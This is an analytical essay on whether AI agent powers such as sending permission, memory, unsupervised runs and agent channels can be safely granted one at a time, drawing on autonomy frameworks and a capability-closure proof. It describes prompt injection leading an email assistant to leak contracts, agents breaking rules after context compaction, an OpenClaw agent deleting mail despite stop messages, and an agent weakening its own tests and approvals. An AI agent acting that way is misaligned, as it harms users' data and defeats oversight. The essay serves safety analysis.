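# Whether AI Agent Affordances Can Be Expanded One at a Time or Interact Combinatorially

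## What it means to grant an AI agent powers one at a time

An AI agent is a computer system that observes an environment and acts on it, usually towards a goal that a person has set. Most current agents are built around a large language model, which only produces text. Other software, which engineers call the harness, turns that text into operations, such as searching a mailbox or running a program, and feeds the results back so that the model can choose its next step. The harness also supplies the model's instructions, tools, permissions and memory, and controls what the model sees at each step. *Natural-Language Agent Harnesses* (2026) includes control over when the agent may stop in its definition of a harness.

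The harness can greatly change a model's results. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (Gertler, Novelli and Floridi, 2026) cites a 50-task test of mobile-app programming on which Claude Opus 4.5 scored 2% in one harness and 12% in another. The sixfold gap is a rough figure because the two runs may not have used equal computing power, but it is large enough that an account of a model's capability is incomplete unless it specifies the harness.

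Developers can widen what an agent does without retraining the model by giving it an affordance, which is something a deployment lets an agent do or keep. The current dispute concerns permissions, persistent memory, longer unsupervised runs and channels to other agents. These affordances differ from the model's own ability. For example, a model may write flawless commands for deleting a database but have no access to one.

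Papers use the word "affordance" differently. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), a study of how people might lose control of AI systems, treats permissions as separate from affordances, so a mailbox would be an affordance and being allowed to send from it would be a permission. *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* (2025), a framework for governing agents, counts an agent's components and design as affordances and reserves "capabilities" for the actions it can carry out. The broad sense of "affordance" is more convenient for asking what happens when a developer adds several affordances to one agent.

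A small company might expand its email assistant's powers one at a time. At first the assistant reads incoming mail and drafts replies for its user to send. It keeps nothing between sessions, works only while the user watches, and doesn't interact with other agents. Then the company gives it permission to send, archive and delete mail without asking. Some weeks later it gets memory, which lets it keep notes on clients and standing instructions between sessions. Next, it is allowed to work through the inbox overnight, unsupervised. Finally, it is allowed to settle meeting times and invoices directly with suppliers' agents. At each stage the company is running a different configuration, meaning a specific combination of model, harness, affordances, safeguards and environment. The environment is included because, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the likelihood and severity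 of losing control of a system depend heavily on where and how people deploy it.

### Two ways the assistant can fail

Anyone can send the assistant text, which exposes it to prompt injection. Prompt injection is text that an agent reads and wrongly treats as an instruction, such as a stranger's message telling the assistant to forward last month's contracts to an outside address. The first version of the assistant would at worst draft an odd reply for the user to throw away. Once the assistant can send mail by itself, it can respond to the same message by sending the contracts outside the company, and during an overnight run nobody is there to notice.

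Developers already consider affordances together for this reason. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), the safety document for an agent that combined a browser, a terminal and access to users' files, warned that prompt injections could do more damage than in earlier products because the agent had more tools at once. OpenAI launched the agent with memory switched off so that attackers could not use injected text to extract what ChatGPT remembered about a user, and left open whether to switch it on later. In one set of tests, where the attack required the agent to fetch sensitive data, the model resisted 67% of the time. That figure excludes the product's other safeguards, but it gives developers a reason to withhold a store of personal data from an agent that already browses the web.

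Context compaction can make an agent lose a rule even without an attacker. A model can take in only a limited amount of text, so when a session runs long, the harness replaces the older part of the history with a shorter summary, and the agent continues from that. Designers tune the summary to keep the task going, so it can leave out a rule from the start of the session that has no bearing on the next step.

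In *Governance Decay*, Chen (2026) measured how often this leads to a violation. Each test session began with a rule, such as never to email anyone outside the company, continued with a stretch of ordinary work, and ended with a request that broke the rule. None of the seven models complied with the request while the rule was fully visible, but after compaction they complied in 30% of runs. For five of the models, a separate model judged whether the summary had kept the rule. The violation rate was 0% when it had and 38% when it had not. Rules in the protected system message, which the harness leaves intact, were not lost. Violations rose from 7% to 28% as Chen cut the summary from 300 words to 15.

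A further experiment in the same study changed which model wrote the summaries. GLM-5.1 broke the rules in 7% of runs when it worked from its own summaries and in 53% when it worked from DeepSeek's. Someone who had tested GLM-5.1 only with its own summaries would have wrongly expected it to be dependable in a different harness.

### Three claims inside one phrase

To say that a developer can grant affordances one at a time is to make three claims, and they can come apart.

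One is that each grant has an observable effect. Tests can miss rare effects. A failure that occurs once in 100 runs has more than a one-in-three chance of not appearing in a 100-run test, and a tester needs 299 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it even once. A single step may also reveal too little. Gertler and colleagues describe an agent that can change its own harness. It first edits a test so that the test accepts incomplete work, then gives a new tool write access, then disables the approval that governed the tool. Someone looking at any one of these changes might not see the loss of control that they produce together.

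Another claim is that effects add up, so a developer who knows what memory does and what sending does also knows what they do together. This is the claim about interaction, and it needs some arithmetic, given below.

The remaining claim is that evidence gathered before a grant still holds after it. This failed in February 2026 for Summer Yue, a director of alignment at Meta, who was using OpenClaw, an agent that ran on her own computer. She had told it to suggest what to archive or delete and to wait for her approval. According to Goldman (2026), in *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great*, this arrangement had worked for weeks in a test inbox. On the real inbox, the agent began deleting mail in bulk and continued despite her messages telling it to stop. Yue explained in a post, which Willison (2026) reproduced on his weblog, that the real inbox was so large that it triggered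 compaction, and the agent lost her instruction.

Yue's diagnosis has gaps. She told other users that she had earlier removed every "be proactive" instruction she could find, but Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* quotes her telling them that she might have missed one and had not worked that part out. Accounts of the damage also differ. Goldman reports that the agent deleted the whole inbox, while the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) records only an attempt to delete emails. Still, Yue had followed the procedure for stepwise expansion by trying the agent somewhere safe and watching it before moving it somewhere that mattered. If she is right about the cause, the agent's weeks of good behaviour on a small inbox were very poor evidence of how it would behave on a large one.

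### What it means for two affordances to interact

Suppose the company measures the share of working days on which confidential material reaches the wrong person, with and without two of the affordances. The numbers are invented.

| | User sends the mail | Assistant sends the mail |
|---|---|---|
| **No memory** | 1% | 2% |
| **Memory** | 3% | 6% |

The assistant's failure rate is 1% with neither memory nor permission to send mail, 2% with only the permission, 3% with only memory, and 6% with both. Separately, the permission adds 1 percentage point and memory adds 2, so adding their effects predicts a rate of 4% with both. The interaction is the 2 points by which the actual rate exceeds that prediction. It is also the difference between the permission's effect with memory (3 points) and without it (1 point).

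*A Tutorial on Interaction* (VanderWeele and Knol, 2014), an introduction for epidemiologists, gives the general form of this. If *p*₁₁ is the rate with both factors present, *p*₁₀ and *p*₀₁ the rates with only one, and *p*₀₀ the rate with neither, the interaction is *p*₁₁ − *p*₁₀ − *p*₀₁ + *p*₀₀. Medical researchers use the same expression in trials where each patient gets one treatment, another, both or neither (*Design and analysis of factorial clinical trials*).

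The rates can also be compared by multiplying. Sending doubles the failure rate with or without memory, and memory triples it with or without sending. Together they multiply it by six, which gives the 6% the company finds. The ratio (*p*₁₁ × *p*₀₀) / (*p*₁₀ × *p*₀₁) is therefore 1, which means the two affordances do not interact on this scale.

Two people can therefore disagree about whether this table shows an interaction and both be right. This happens with real data too. In lung cancer figures that VanderWeele and Knol reprint, the risk was 0.11% for people exposed to neither smoking nor asbestos, 0.67% for asbestos alone, 0.95% for smoking alone and 4.5% for both. Adding the separate effects predicts about 1.5%, which is far too low, and multiplying them predicts about 5.8%, which is somewhat too high. VanderWeele and Knol note that if both factors have any effect, they must interact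 on at least one of these two scales, additive or multiplicative. Saying only that affordances interact is therefore almost uninformative. The important questions are how large the interaction is, on which scale, and whether it raises the failure rate above what people will tolerate.

For a decision about deployment, adding is usually the better scale, because the harm to the company depends on how many contracts leak rather than on the ratio between leak rates. Multiplying also breaks down when a rate is zero. If the assistant has no way to pass information to anyone, giving it memory leaks nothing, and doubling a rate of zero still gives zero. Once it can send information, the contents of its memory can be stolen. Two affordances that are harmless apart can be harmful together in this way, and the interaction shows up only on the additive scale.

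### Testing separately and testing cumulatively

Suppose the company will accept a failure rate of up to 5%. Under separate testing, it tests each affordance alone against the baseline and, if each passes, infers that all of them together are safe. The failure rate is 2% with sending and 3% with memory, so both pass. Adding their separate effects to the baseline gives an expected rate of 4%, so the company switches on both, but the actual rate is 6%.

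Cumulative testing means adding one affordance at a time and retesting the whole configuration after each addition. The company would grant sending, measure 2%, add memory, measure 6%, and stop. It would not have to assume that effects add up, because it would have measured the combination. It could still misread the cause, because the increase attributed to each affordance depends on the order in which they are granted. In this order, sending appears to add 1 point and memory 4. If the company had granted memory first, memory would have appeared to add 2 points and sending 3.

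If everything else is fixed, four affordances that are each either on or off give 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 configurations. Separate testing covers five of them, the baseline and each affordance alone, and misses every configuration with two or more affordances. A cumulative path also covers five, from no affordances to all four, in one of 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 possible orders. It includes only one of the six pairs and one of the four triples. Affordances can also vary by degree (a run may last an hour or a week), and three settings for each would give 81 configurations instead of 16.

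The 11 configurations that a cumulative path leaves untested matter because the company may end up running them when users switch features off or engineers withdraw a permission after a fault. Removing an affordance can also make the system less safe. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of how AI could cause catastrophe, notes that extra resources can improve verification, monitoring and recovery. If one of the assistant's channels leads to a second agent that checks outgoing mail, closing that channel leaves the company with fewer affordances and possibly more leaks. Cumulative testing also doesn't protect against Yue's problem, because even a full retest in a small inbox doesn't show how the assistant will behave in a larger one.

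### The positions in dispute

Those who think stepwise expansion works argue that a developer can watch the agent, pause it and withdraw a power. *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* comes close to this view when it analyses a system by its separate capabilities, so that riskier systems face stricter controls. Schemes that rank agents by autonomy level share some of the view's assumptions. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, advise organisations to test in stages, from simulation to deployment, gradually increasing exposure to possible harm.

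Yet Reid and colleagues also insist that agents that are safe individually may not be safe as a group, which is the core of the opposing view that the method fails for combinations. The two statements are compatible, because testing the whole system in stages is one way to avoid inferring its safety from that of its parts, though the tester must retest the whole system each time. Su, Luo and colleagues (2025) go further in *A Survey on Autonomy-Induced Security Risks in Large Model-Based Agents*, arguing that each new level of autonomy, as agents gain memory, planning and tools, brings a qualitative shift in risk and does not simply extend the earlier risks. They base this on a classification of agents and known attacks and do not measure an interaction. *The Loss of Control Playbook* makes the more guarded claim that researchers have no agreed way to account for capabilities that compound,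 and that thresholds for single capabilities are unlikely to capture the effect. A formal proof that safe sets of capabilities can be unsafe together supports the opposing view in principle.

A third group accepts that some combinations are dangerous but still defends the method, because most combinations are harmless and developers can find or block the rest. Chen's main experiment offers some support. Putting the rule back into the agent's context after every compaction, which took about 47 tokens (roughly, word fragments), brought violations back to 0%. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safse when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) describes safeguards against another known danger, which arises when an agent can both read private data and open links. Opening a link sends the full web address to the site, which commonly logs it, so the agent can leak the data inside an address without any permission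 to send mail. Both fixes came after somebody had worked out which combination was dangerous. This group and the sceptics disagree about how often developers can do that before an accident, whether there are 16 configurations or many more.

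## What autonomy-level frameworks assume

An organisation that has to approve dozens of agents can't test every configuration of each one. Under several frameworks, it can instead assign each agent a level, usually from 1 to 5, and apply the rules attached to that level. This works only if everything the level leaves out stays the same after the level is assigned.

### Levels defined by the user's role

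*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines an agent's autonomy as how far its designers intend it to work without its user's involvement. It sets out five levels based on the role left to the user, who may be a person or another agent. Here is how the levels might apply when the company's email assistant handles a client's complaint.

| Level | User's role | What happens |
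|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The user writes the reply and asks the assistant for help with the wording |
| 2 | Collaborator | The two share the work, and the user can edit the assistant's part or take over at any point |
| 3 | Consultant | The assistant plans and writes the reply, asking the user about preferences along the way |
| 4 | Approver | The assistant deals with the complaint and turns to the user only when it is stuck or needs a consequential step approved |
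| 5 | Observer | The assistant does everything, and the user can only read the log or switch it off |

Feng and colleagues argue that developers can choose an agent's level of autonomy and needn't accept the highest one that the model's ability would allow. To show this, they imagine an agent whose model, tools and computer stay fixed, and describe how it would behave at each level when asked for a report on the economic impact of generative AI in the United States. They also separate autonomy from agency, the capacity to form an intention and carry it out, which depends heavily on the agent's tools. An agent that can only call a calculator has little agency, but it has high autonomy if it runs unsupervised in the background all day.

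The thought experiment shows that a designer can change the level and leave everything else alone, but not that everything else stays the same when a real developer raises the level. In the same essay, Feng and colleagues say that level 4 agents bring extra security concerns because they store sensitive information such as the user's credentials. A developer who moves an agent from level 3 to level 4 may therefore also be giving it sensitive information to store.

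Ability is also hard to keep out of the definition of autonomy. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026), a survey of how researchers evaluate agents, defines autonomy as an agent's capacity to operate without external guidance, which makes autonomy an ability. The test that Feng and colleagues propose for assigning a level also depends on ability. An evaluator first runs the agent alone on a set of tasks, and if it reaches a chosen score, it counts as level 5. If it falls short, the user starts giving approvals, then advice, and so on until the agent passes. A stronger model would let the agent pass with less help and so earn a higher level, even if nobody had redesigned how it interacts with its user.

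### Two assistants at level 4

One email assistant works on a public enquiries inbox and keeps nothing between sessions. It can label and archive messages, and it asks before deleting any. Another works on a director's mailbox and keeps notes on clients from one session to the next. It can write to any address, and it asks before sending an attachment. Both are at level 4 because they plan and carry out their own work and turn to the user only for approval.

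Now a stranger sends each of them a message containing a prompt injection. The enquiries assistant might archive something important, and a member of staff would have to find it. The director's assistant might paste its client notes into an email and send it to the stranger. Since the email has no attachment, nobody is asked to approve it. That assistant might also save the stranger's instruction in its notes and act on it again a month later.

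An autonomy level describes when the user has input into what the agent does. It leaves out what the agent can do between those points, what information it has and how long a bad instruction can keep affecting it. Agents at the same level can therefore differ widely. Feng and colleagues put both Voyager, an agent that plays the video game *Minecraft*, and The AI Scientist, which automates research, at level 5.

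### Adding a second scale

One remedy is to rate the agent's powers separately. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (Safin and Balta, 2026) plots an adapted version of the user-role levels against five levels of agency, defined as what the agent can perceive and affect. At agency level 1, the agent works only from material someone gives it. At level 2 it has safe local tools, and at level 3 it can read outside sources. At level 4 it can make changes that are easy to undo, such as saving a draft, and at level 5 changes that are hard to undo, such as making a payment.

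A designer can adjust either an agent's autonomy or its agency, but Safin and Balta argue that the sensible range for one depends on the level of the other. The more an agent does by itself, the fewer chances a person has to catch its mistakes, so the less it should be able to change. This is close to a claim that autonomy and agency interact. They draw the relationship as curves joining equally acceptable designs, which they present as a sketch, not as measurements.

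One worked example is an agent that sorts incoming documents for a public body. Adding a tool for sending email let the agent act as well as read, so its designers had to plan human oversight to match. They considered having an expert approve every email. As the sorting became more accurate, they dropped that check from the working system and sent only low-confidence cases to a person.

Even with both scales, a reviewer could give the two assistants above the same rating. The enquiries assistant is at agency level 4 because archiving is easy to undo. Safin and Balta also put the document sorter's emails at level 4, partly because the recipients can correct a mistake. That's reasonable when the recipients are colleagues, but client notes sent to a stranger can't be recalled. A careful reviewer would put the director's assistant at level 5, but would first have to realize that the notes could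 go to a stranger.

The scale also ranks reading below writing. An agent that can read private files and open web links is only at level 3, yet it can leak the files through the addresses it opens. OpenAI built its link safeguards to prevent this kind of leak. Neither axis covers memory. Safin and Balta hold it fixed, along with the choice of model, and call this a "deliberate simplification". They accept that two systems with the same tools and the same autonomy may perform very differently because of their internal design, including how they manage memory.

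*Separating Capability from Permission* (Zheng, Dong and colleagues, 2026) uses its second scale for ability. The framework was written for reviewing agents at the oil company ExxonMobil, and it gives each system a capability level from C1 to C5 and an allowed autonomy level from A1 to A5. At A1 an agent does single tasks on request, and at A2 it only advises. At A3 it acts under supervision, which means that a person approves its actions or that there is some way to reverse or limit them. At A4 it pursues a goal within preset limits without anyone approving the steps, and at A5 it runs by itself under policies that people have written. The capability level sets a ceiling on autonomy, so a C4 system can't go above A4. Reviewers then look for a level at which the risk is acceptable, and if even A1 is too risky, the system needs a redesign.

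Zheng and colleagues' main example is a C4 system that finds and repairs gaps in drilling data. ExxonMobil runs it at A3 because an unsupervised repair could corrupt other data downstream. Each component agent is only C3, but the combination reaches C4 because a supervising agent can chain them together to find a gap, work out its cause and start the repair. Zheng and colleagues conclude that reviewers should rate the composed system and not its parts, so they clearly reject separate testing for capability.

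Zheng and colleagues are less careful about the step from one allowed level to the next. An organisation can run the system at A2, build confidence, improve its means of undoing mistakes and then move to A3 "without re-assessing the underlying capability level". This is correct by their definitions, since capability means what the system could do whether or not anyone lets it. But at A2 people carry out every repair and can quietly ignore a bad recommendation. The organisation therefore gains confidence in the agent's advice when a person filters it, and would then rely on that confidence for an agent that starts repairs itself. The supervision required at A3 covers some of that gap, but it covers less if the error is one of the "silent data-quality regressions" they warn about, because people can reverse an action only if somebody notices that it went wrong.

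Their capability levels also depend partly on the configuration. A statistical model that forecasts a market is C1 on its own, while an agent that calls the same model and also reasons over market sentiment and internal business knowledge is C2. Adding a data source can therefore raise a capability level that reviewers were treating as settled.

### Registering risks element by element

*With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* sets out the Agentic Risk & Capability Framework. The framework breaks an agent into elements such as its model, memory, access controls and ability to run code, rather than assigning it a single autonomy level. Reviewers trace each risk to one element and score its impact and likelihood from 1 to 5. Any risk that passes the organisation's thresholds needs controls. The draft register lists 46 risks, including two for memory. Somebody may plant false or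 malicious content in it, and it may carry sensitive data from one context into another.

A register like this would immediately distinguish the two assistants, because it would list the risks of memory and of sending official communications only for the director's assistant. The website for the *Agentic Risk & Capability Framework*, from Singapore's government technology agency, GovTech, distinguishes baseline risks, which apply to every agent, from risks specific to each capability. This makes the register easy to extend, since a reviewer who learns of a new capability adds its risks to the list. But the procedure doesn't prompt the reviewer to check whether risks already on the list have become more serious.

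The framework's worked example, a hypothetical research agent that searches the web and writes reports, shows why that question matters. Planted memory gets a likelihood of 1 out of 5, partly because only the system's owner can update the memory store. Weak authentication of tools gets an impact of 1 because the agent has no privileged actions. Each score is assigned to one element but depends on a fact about another. If a developer later let the agent save notes from the websites it reads, malicious websites could reach its memory, and prompt injection through such websites already has a likelihood of 5. A team that treated this as an access-control change and rescored only those entries would leave the likelihood of planted memory at 1.

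*With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* lists risks from the interaction of two or more capabilities as a common form of residual risk, the risk that remains after controls are in place. It calls for organisations to add further measures if too much risk remains. It also covers some interactions among agents, such as one agent's error spreading to others. But it gives no procedure for finding dangerous combinations of capabilities within a single agent, and it reports no empirical evaluation of the framework.

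### What has to happen after a change

The frameworks differ most over what a developer must do after changing an agent. The risk register is reviewed at regular intervals, so a review may come long after an agent has changed. Safin and Balta expect designers to reconsider oversight when they add a tool, but set no formal rule. Zheng and colleagues want reviewers to judge the allowed autonomy level in the full operating environment, including the harness, but don't list the changes that should prompt a reassessment.

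Feng and colleagues propose autonomy certificates, which would state the highest level at which an agent may operate, given its technical specifications (such as its model, prompts and tools) and its operating environment. A third party, such as a government body, a nonprofit or a company, would issue them. To get a certificate, a developer would submit a working copy of the agent and an "autonomy case", an argument with evidence that the agent behaves at a given level and no higher. The issuer would then run its own private tests. A change to the specifications or the environment can invalidate the certificate, and the developer would have to apply again. One of their examples is adding a tool that can alter a database, which creates new situations in which the agent should ask for approval.

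*Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (Shajari, 2026), a newer proposal, extends the rule from certificates to the agent's powers. In the system it describes, evidence counts only while it is valid and applies to current conditions. When the model, tools, memory, harness or environment changes in a way that affects the evidence, the system reassesses what the agent may do. A trading agent approved for calm markets could lose its power to trade during a crash, even though the agent had not changed. The system would also refuse an order that it had approved before the crash and that was still in the queue.

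Shajari tested this only with a simulated broker. The system also depends on someone having recorded what each piece of evidence relies on, since it uses those records to determine what to recheck. If nobody recorded that the email tool was tested with memory off, turning memory on would not trigger a recheck of that test.

### In defence of levels

Much of this criticism treats levels as a model of risk, but their designers mostly offer them as a tool for communication and approval. Zheng and colleagues want lawyers, engineers and risk officers to reach the same answer about the same system, and they warn that people will apply a complicated framework inconsistently or ignore it. Labels such as "eyes on" for A3 and "mind off" for A5 serve that purpose well, unlike a list of 81 configurations.

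The user's role is also the right thing to measure for some decisions. The European think tank interface argues that responsibility for harm should shift towards developers as agents leave their users less control, and draws a parallel with Britain's law on automated vehicles. That argument depends much more on whether the user could have stopped the agent than on whether the agent has memory.

No one has to use an autonomy level alone. In *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, the country's digital ministry (MDDI) summarises a government framework under which organisations should limit both an agent's autonomy and its access to tools and data. Feng and colleagues say that an autonomy case can support a safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe in a stated setting, but they don't claim that it replaces one. They also criticise company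 safety frameworks for relying on whether an agent can complete a task entirely alone. They point out that a level 5 agent that can earn money by itself carries similar risks to a level 4 agent that can do so after one click of approval.

This defence answers the charge that certificates ignore the configuration, because each certificate covers only one configuration. But it also limits what a renewed certificate can show about safety. Suppose the company has a level 4 certificate for an assistant that sends mail, and then adds memory. Renewal might be quick, since Feng and colleagues allow a faster procedure for minor updates and memory needn't change when the assistant asks for approval. The issuer would test the new version, find that it still behaves at level 4 and correctly renew the certificate. Yet in the invented figures used earlier, adding memory raised the share of days with a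 leak from 2% to 6%.

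## A proof that safe sets of capabilities can be unsafe together

The leak rates used so far are invented, so they illustrate an interaction but don't prove that one is possible. *Capability Safety as Datalog* (Spera, 2026) restates a short proof, first published in an earlier preprint, that two sets of capabilities can each be safe alone but unsafe together. The proof starts from rules about what an agent can do once it has certain things. The analyst supplies these rules without measuring a real agent. The proof's implications for adding affordances one at a time therefore depend on whether real affordances behave like these rules and whether anyone can write the rules down.

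### From rules to a closure

A "capability" in this framework is broader than an affordance. It can be something a developer grants, something that follows from those grants, or an unwanted outcome. Spera connects capabilities with hyperedges, which are arrows that can start from several items at once, unlike the one-to-one arrows of an ordinary dependency diagram. Each hyperedge is a rule that applies only when all its inputs are present. A set of capabilities together with these rules is a capability hypergraph.

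Suppose the email company grants its assistant three capabilities: reading strangers' mail (*i*), remembering things between sessions (*m*) and sending mail without asking (*s*). The analyst writes two rules. Under the first, *i* and *m* together yield *p*, meaning a stranger's instruction can remain in the assistant's notes. Under the second, *p* and *s* together yield *f*, meaning the assistant can send mail in response to a stranger's old instruction. The company forbids *f*.

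To compute the closure of a set of capabilities, the analyst fires every rule whose inputs are all present, adds the outputs to the set, and repeats until nothing new appears. Starting from {*i*, *m*, *s*}, the first round adds *p*, the second adds *f*, and the third adds nothing. A set is safe if its closure contains nothing forbidden, and the safe region is the collection of all safe sets. Every pair of these capabilities is safe, since {*i*, *m*} yields only *p*, and {*i*, *s*} and {*m*, *s*} yield nothing new. All three together are unsafe because their closure contains the forbidden *f*, so a developer who tested every pair would still miss the problem.

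The proof itself needs only three items and one rule, which is that *u*₁ and *u*₂ together yield the forbidden *f*.

| Starting set | Closure | Safe? |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Nothing | Yes |
| *u*₁ | *u*₁ | Yes |
| *u*₂ | *u*₂ | Yes |
| *u*₁ and *u*₂ | *u*₁, *u*₂ and *f* | No |

The sets {*u*₁} and {*u*₂} are both in the safe region, but their union is not, which completes the proof. If we count failure as 1 and safety as 0, the interaction on the additive scale is 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1, the largest value it can take. On the multiplicative scale, the ratio is 0/0, which is undefined.

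The proof depends on the rule having two inputs. If every rule had only one input, anything the combined set could reach would follow from a single starting capability. Whichever set contained that capability could reach the same outcome by itself, so two safe sets would always be safe together.

Spera acknowledges that the mathematics is old, since logicians have long known that such rules correspond to Horn clauses, a simple kind of if-then statement. Spera's contribution is to show that the framework exactly matches part of Datalog, a database query language, so analysts can use existing methods. Spera also has a commercial interest in the subject, since the corresponding address is at a company, Minerva CQ, and a patent filing accompanies the work. That interest matters little for the proof, which readers can check quickly, but it matters more for claims about how useful the framework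 is. The proof shows only that a dangerous combination exists wherever a joint rule has a forbidden output, not how many such rules a real agent has.

### Finding the dangerous combinations

The set {*i*, *m*, *s*} is a minimal unsafe set: it is unsafe, but removing any one member makes it safe. Every unsafe set contains at least one minimal unsafe set, so a complete list of the minimal ones would identify every dangerous combination.

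Testers could also use such a list to check a coalition, which is a group of agents working together. They would pool the agents' capabilities and look for a minimal unsafe set in the pool. Suppose one agent reads strangers' mail and keeps notes, while another sends mail. They have all of {*i*, *m*, *s*} only when pooled, so each could run safely by itself for months and still be unsafe once connected to the other.

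This test treats everything one agent has as available to the whole group, which may be too cautious. If the channel between the two agents carries only meeting times, a planted instruction might never get across, yet the coalition would still fail the test. The analyst could fix this by adding a wider channel as an input to the second rule, but only after realising that the channel matters.

Checking any one configuration takes little computation. A program can give each rule a counter of missing inputs, lower the counter when an input arrives, and fire the rule when the counter reaches zero. The work grows with the number of capabilities plus the product of the number of rules and the most inputs any rule has. For 12 capabilities and 20 rules with up to three inputs each, that is roughly 12 + 60 = 72 steps. Checking every combination of the 12 capabilities would take 4,096 such calculations.

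Finding all the minimal unsafe sets is hard because there can be so many of them. Suppose a forbidden outcome requires 20 steps and the agent has two interchangeable tools for each step. Every choice of one tool per step is a minimal unsafe set, so 40 tools produce 2²⁰, or more than a million, such sets. Spera notes that a program can list the sets in time that grows manageably with their number, but that helps little when there are this many.

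Spera also claims that deciding whether a given set is minimal and unsafe is coNP-complete, which would put it in a class of problems with no known fast general method. This can't be right unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt, because a tester can decide the question quickly by computing the closure of the set and of each set left after removing one member. For {*i*, *m*, *s*}, this takes four quick calculations. A developer who only wants to know whether a particular coalition is safe can compute one closure, that of the pooled capabilities, and doesn't need a list of minimal unsafe sets.

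### Granting capabilities in steps

Testing each capability separately fails in this framework even when every test is perfect. The company would correctly find that *i*, *m* and *s* are each safe alone, but wrongly infer that they are safe together. Repeating the tests wouldn't help, because they contain no error.

The theorem shows that testing capabilities separately can miss unsafe combinations, but cumulative testing still catches them if the analyst knows all the rules. Suppose the company grants *i* and finds nothing new, then adds *m* and finds *p*, which is permitted. When it considers adding *s*, it finds that the closure would contain *f*, so it withholds the permission to send. The order of the grants doesn't matter, because whichever one completes a minimal unsafe set will bring *f* into the closure.

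Spera proposes a stepwise method that calculates what an agent can already reach from its current configuration and which further capabilities it could safely acquire. The method can also handle rule changes, such as a software update that gives an old tool a new use. If any input to the new rule is missing, the closure stays the same. Otherwise, the method adds the rule's output and works forward from there without starting again.

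However, the method relies partly on a shortlist of capabilities that would each supply the last missing input to some rule, and it wrongly assumes that every safe expansion begins with one of these. In the three-item example, an agent that starts with nothing can safely acquire *u*₁, but *u*₁ isn't on the shortlist because the rule also requires *u*₂. A developer can avoid this problem by computing the closure for every candidate grant.

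Cumulative testing has another advantage in this framework. Removing capabilities can never cause an extra rule to fire, so every subset of a safe set is safe. If the assistant is safe with all four affordances switched on, it is also safe in the 11 configurations that a cumulative path leaves untested, so one test of the most permissive configuration would be enough.

The original version of the framework also includes a false theorem, that adding a capability to a set never enlarges the closure by more than adding it to a subset would. If the theorem were true, it would be even more reassuring, because a developer could treat the effect of granting a capability to an agent with no others as an upper limit on the effect of granting it later.

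The three-item example contradicts this. Adding *u*₂ to the empty set enlarges the closure from zero elements to one, while adding it to {*u*₁} enlarges the closure from one element to three, so the gain rises from 1 to 2. The published argument mistakenly treats the number of elements in a closure as a rank, a measure that does have diminishing returns. A guarantee about greedily choosing the capability with the largest gain at each step relied on this theorem, so that guarantee fails too.

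The proof that safe sets can be unsafe together uses neither claim, so it still holds. But the failure of diminishing returns matters for anyone expanding an agent's powers in steps. If a rule has five inputs, the first four grants may each add only the capability granted, while the fifth also adds everything the rule unlocks. Four uneventful grants would be no evidence that the fifth will be uneventful, so the developer has to test the fifth configuration.

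### Capabilities that protect

The subset property holds only if no capability protects against harm. Spera states the assumption that safety "can only be lost, never gained, as capabilities are added". A tool *a* that holds each outgoing message until the user approves it violates this assumption. The company might reasonably judge {*i*, *m*, *s*, *a*} safe, even though its subset {*i*, *m*, *s*} is unsafe.

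To represent this, the analyst would need a rule that *p* and *s* yield *f* unless *a* is present. Spera proves that the framework can't express rules like this, where adding something can make an unsafe set safe. Spera does use an extension of Datalog that allows "not", but only to report results, such as which capabilities are newly within reach. The rules by which some capabilities produce others remain purely additive.

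The 11 untested configurations matter again once a developer can switch off safeguards, because a successful test with the approval tool in place is no evidence about what happens after an engineer disables the tool.

The analyst can get around this by listing "sending with approval" and "sending without approval" as two different capabilities, so that removing the approval tool counts as granting a new capability. The rules then only add capabilities, and the subset property holds again. But this works only for safeguards that somebody has recognised. For example, the assistant's memory holds both its client notes and its standing instructions. Withdrawing memory removes a place where a stranger's instruction could persist, but it also removes any instruction never to send contracts outside the company. An analyst who listed memory as a single capability would wrongly conclude that withdrawing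 it could only make the assistant safer.

The framework also represents only whether an outcome is possible, not how often it happens. In OpenAI's tests, its agent resisted some prompt injections and not others, whereas a rule in a capability hypergraph either exists or doesn't. A strict analyst would write a rule that reading strangers' mail and sending mail together yield a leak, which would classify almost every useful email assistant as unsafe. The basic framework can't distinguish a failure rate of 4%, which the company in the earlier example would accept, from one of 6%, which it wouldn't. Spera treats probabilities as unfinished work. Calculating them is manageable if rules fire independently but hard in general if they don't.

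### How common joint rules are

Joint dependencies are common in ordinary tool use. Spera reports them in 42.6% of 900 trajectories, which are records of the steps an agent takes to complete a task. The original study drew the trajectories from two public benchmarks and found joint dependencies in 47.4% of the 500 from ToolBench and 36.5% of the 400 from TaskBench.

These are task dependencies, not harms. For example, an assistant has a joint dependency if it needs both a client's address and the amount owed before it can prepare an invoice. The figure shows that rules with several inputs describe agents' work realistically, but it doesn't measure how often such rules lead to something forbidden.

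The figure is somewhat uncertain. The same team processed both benchmarks in the same way, using an automated rule to infer the dependencies in ToolBench. Two people checked a tenth of the trajectories by hand, and they agreed well on the ToolBench sample. The team planned to repeat the count on two more benchmarks but did not yet have those results when the study appeared.

*Capability Safety as Datalog* makes the data look more relevant to safety than they are. It describes the trajectories as sessions from a telecoms deployment with 12 capabilities. It reports that a simple planning program produced violations in 38.2% of sessions with joint dependencies, and presents each violation as a case of two safe sets becoming unsafe together. In the original experiment, a violation meant that the planner had started a step before all its inputs had arrived. That is a scheduling error, almost the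 opposite of the situation in the theorem, where the danger comes from having all the inputs.

To estimate how often affordances combine dangerously, researchers would have to count the joint rules that produce harms. *Unsafe Only in Combination*, a 2026 conference paper, gives one example, in which an untrusted message, a private database and an outbound tool may each be useful alone but together let an attacker extract data.

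### Whether anyone can know the rules

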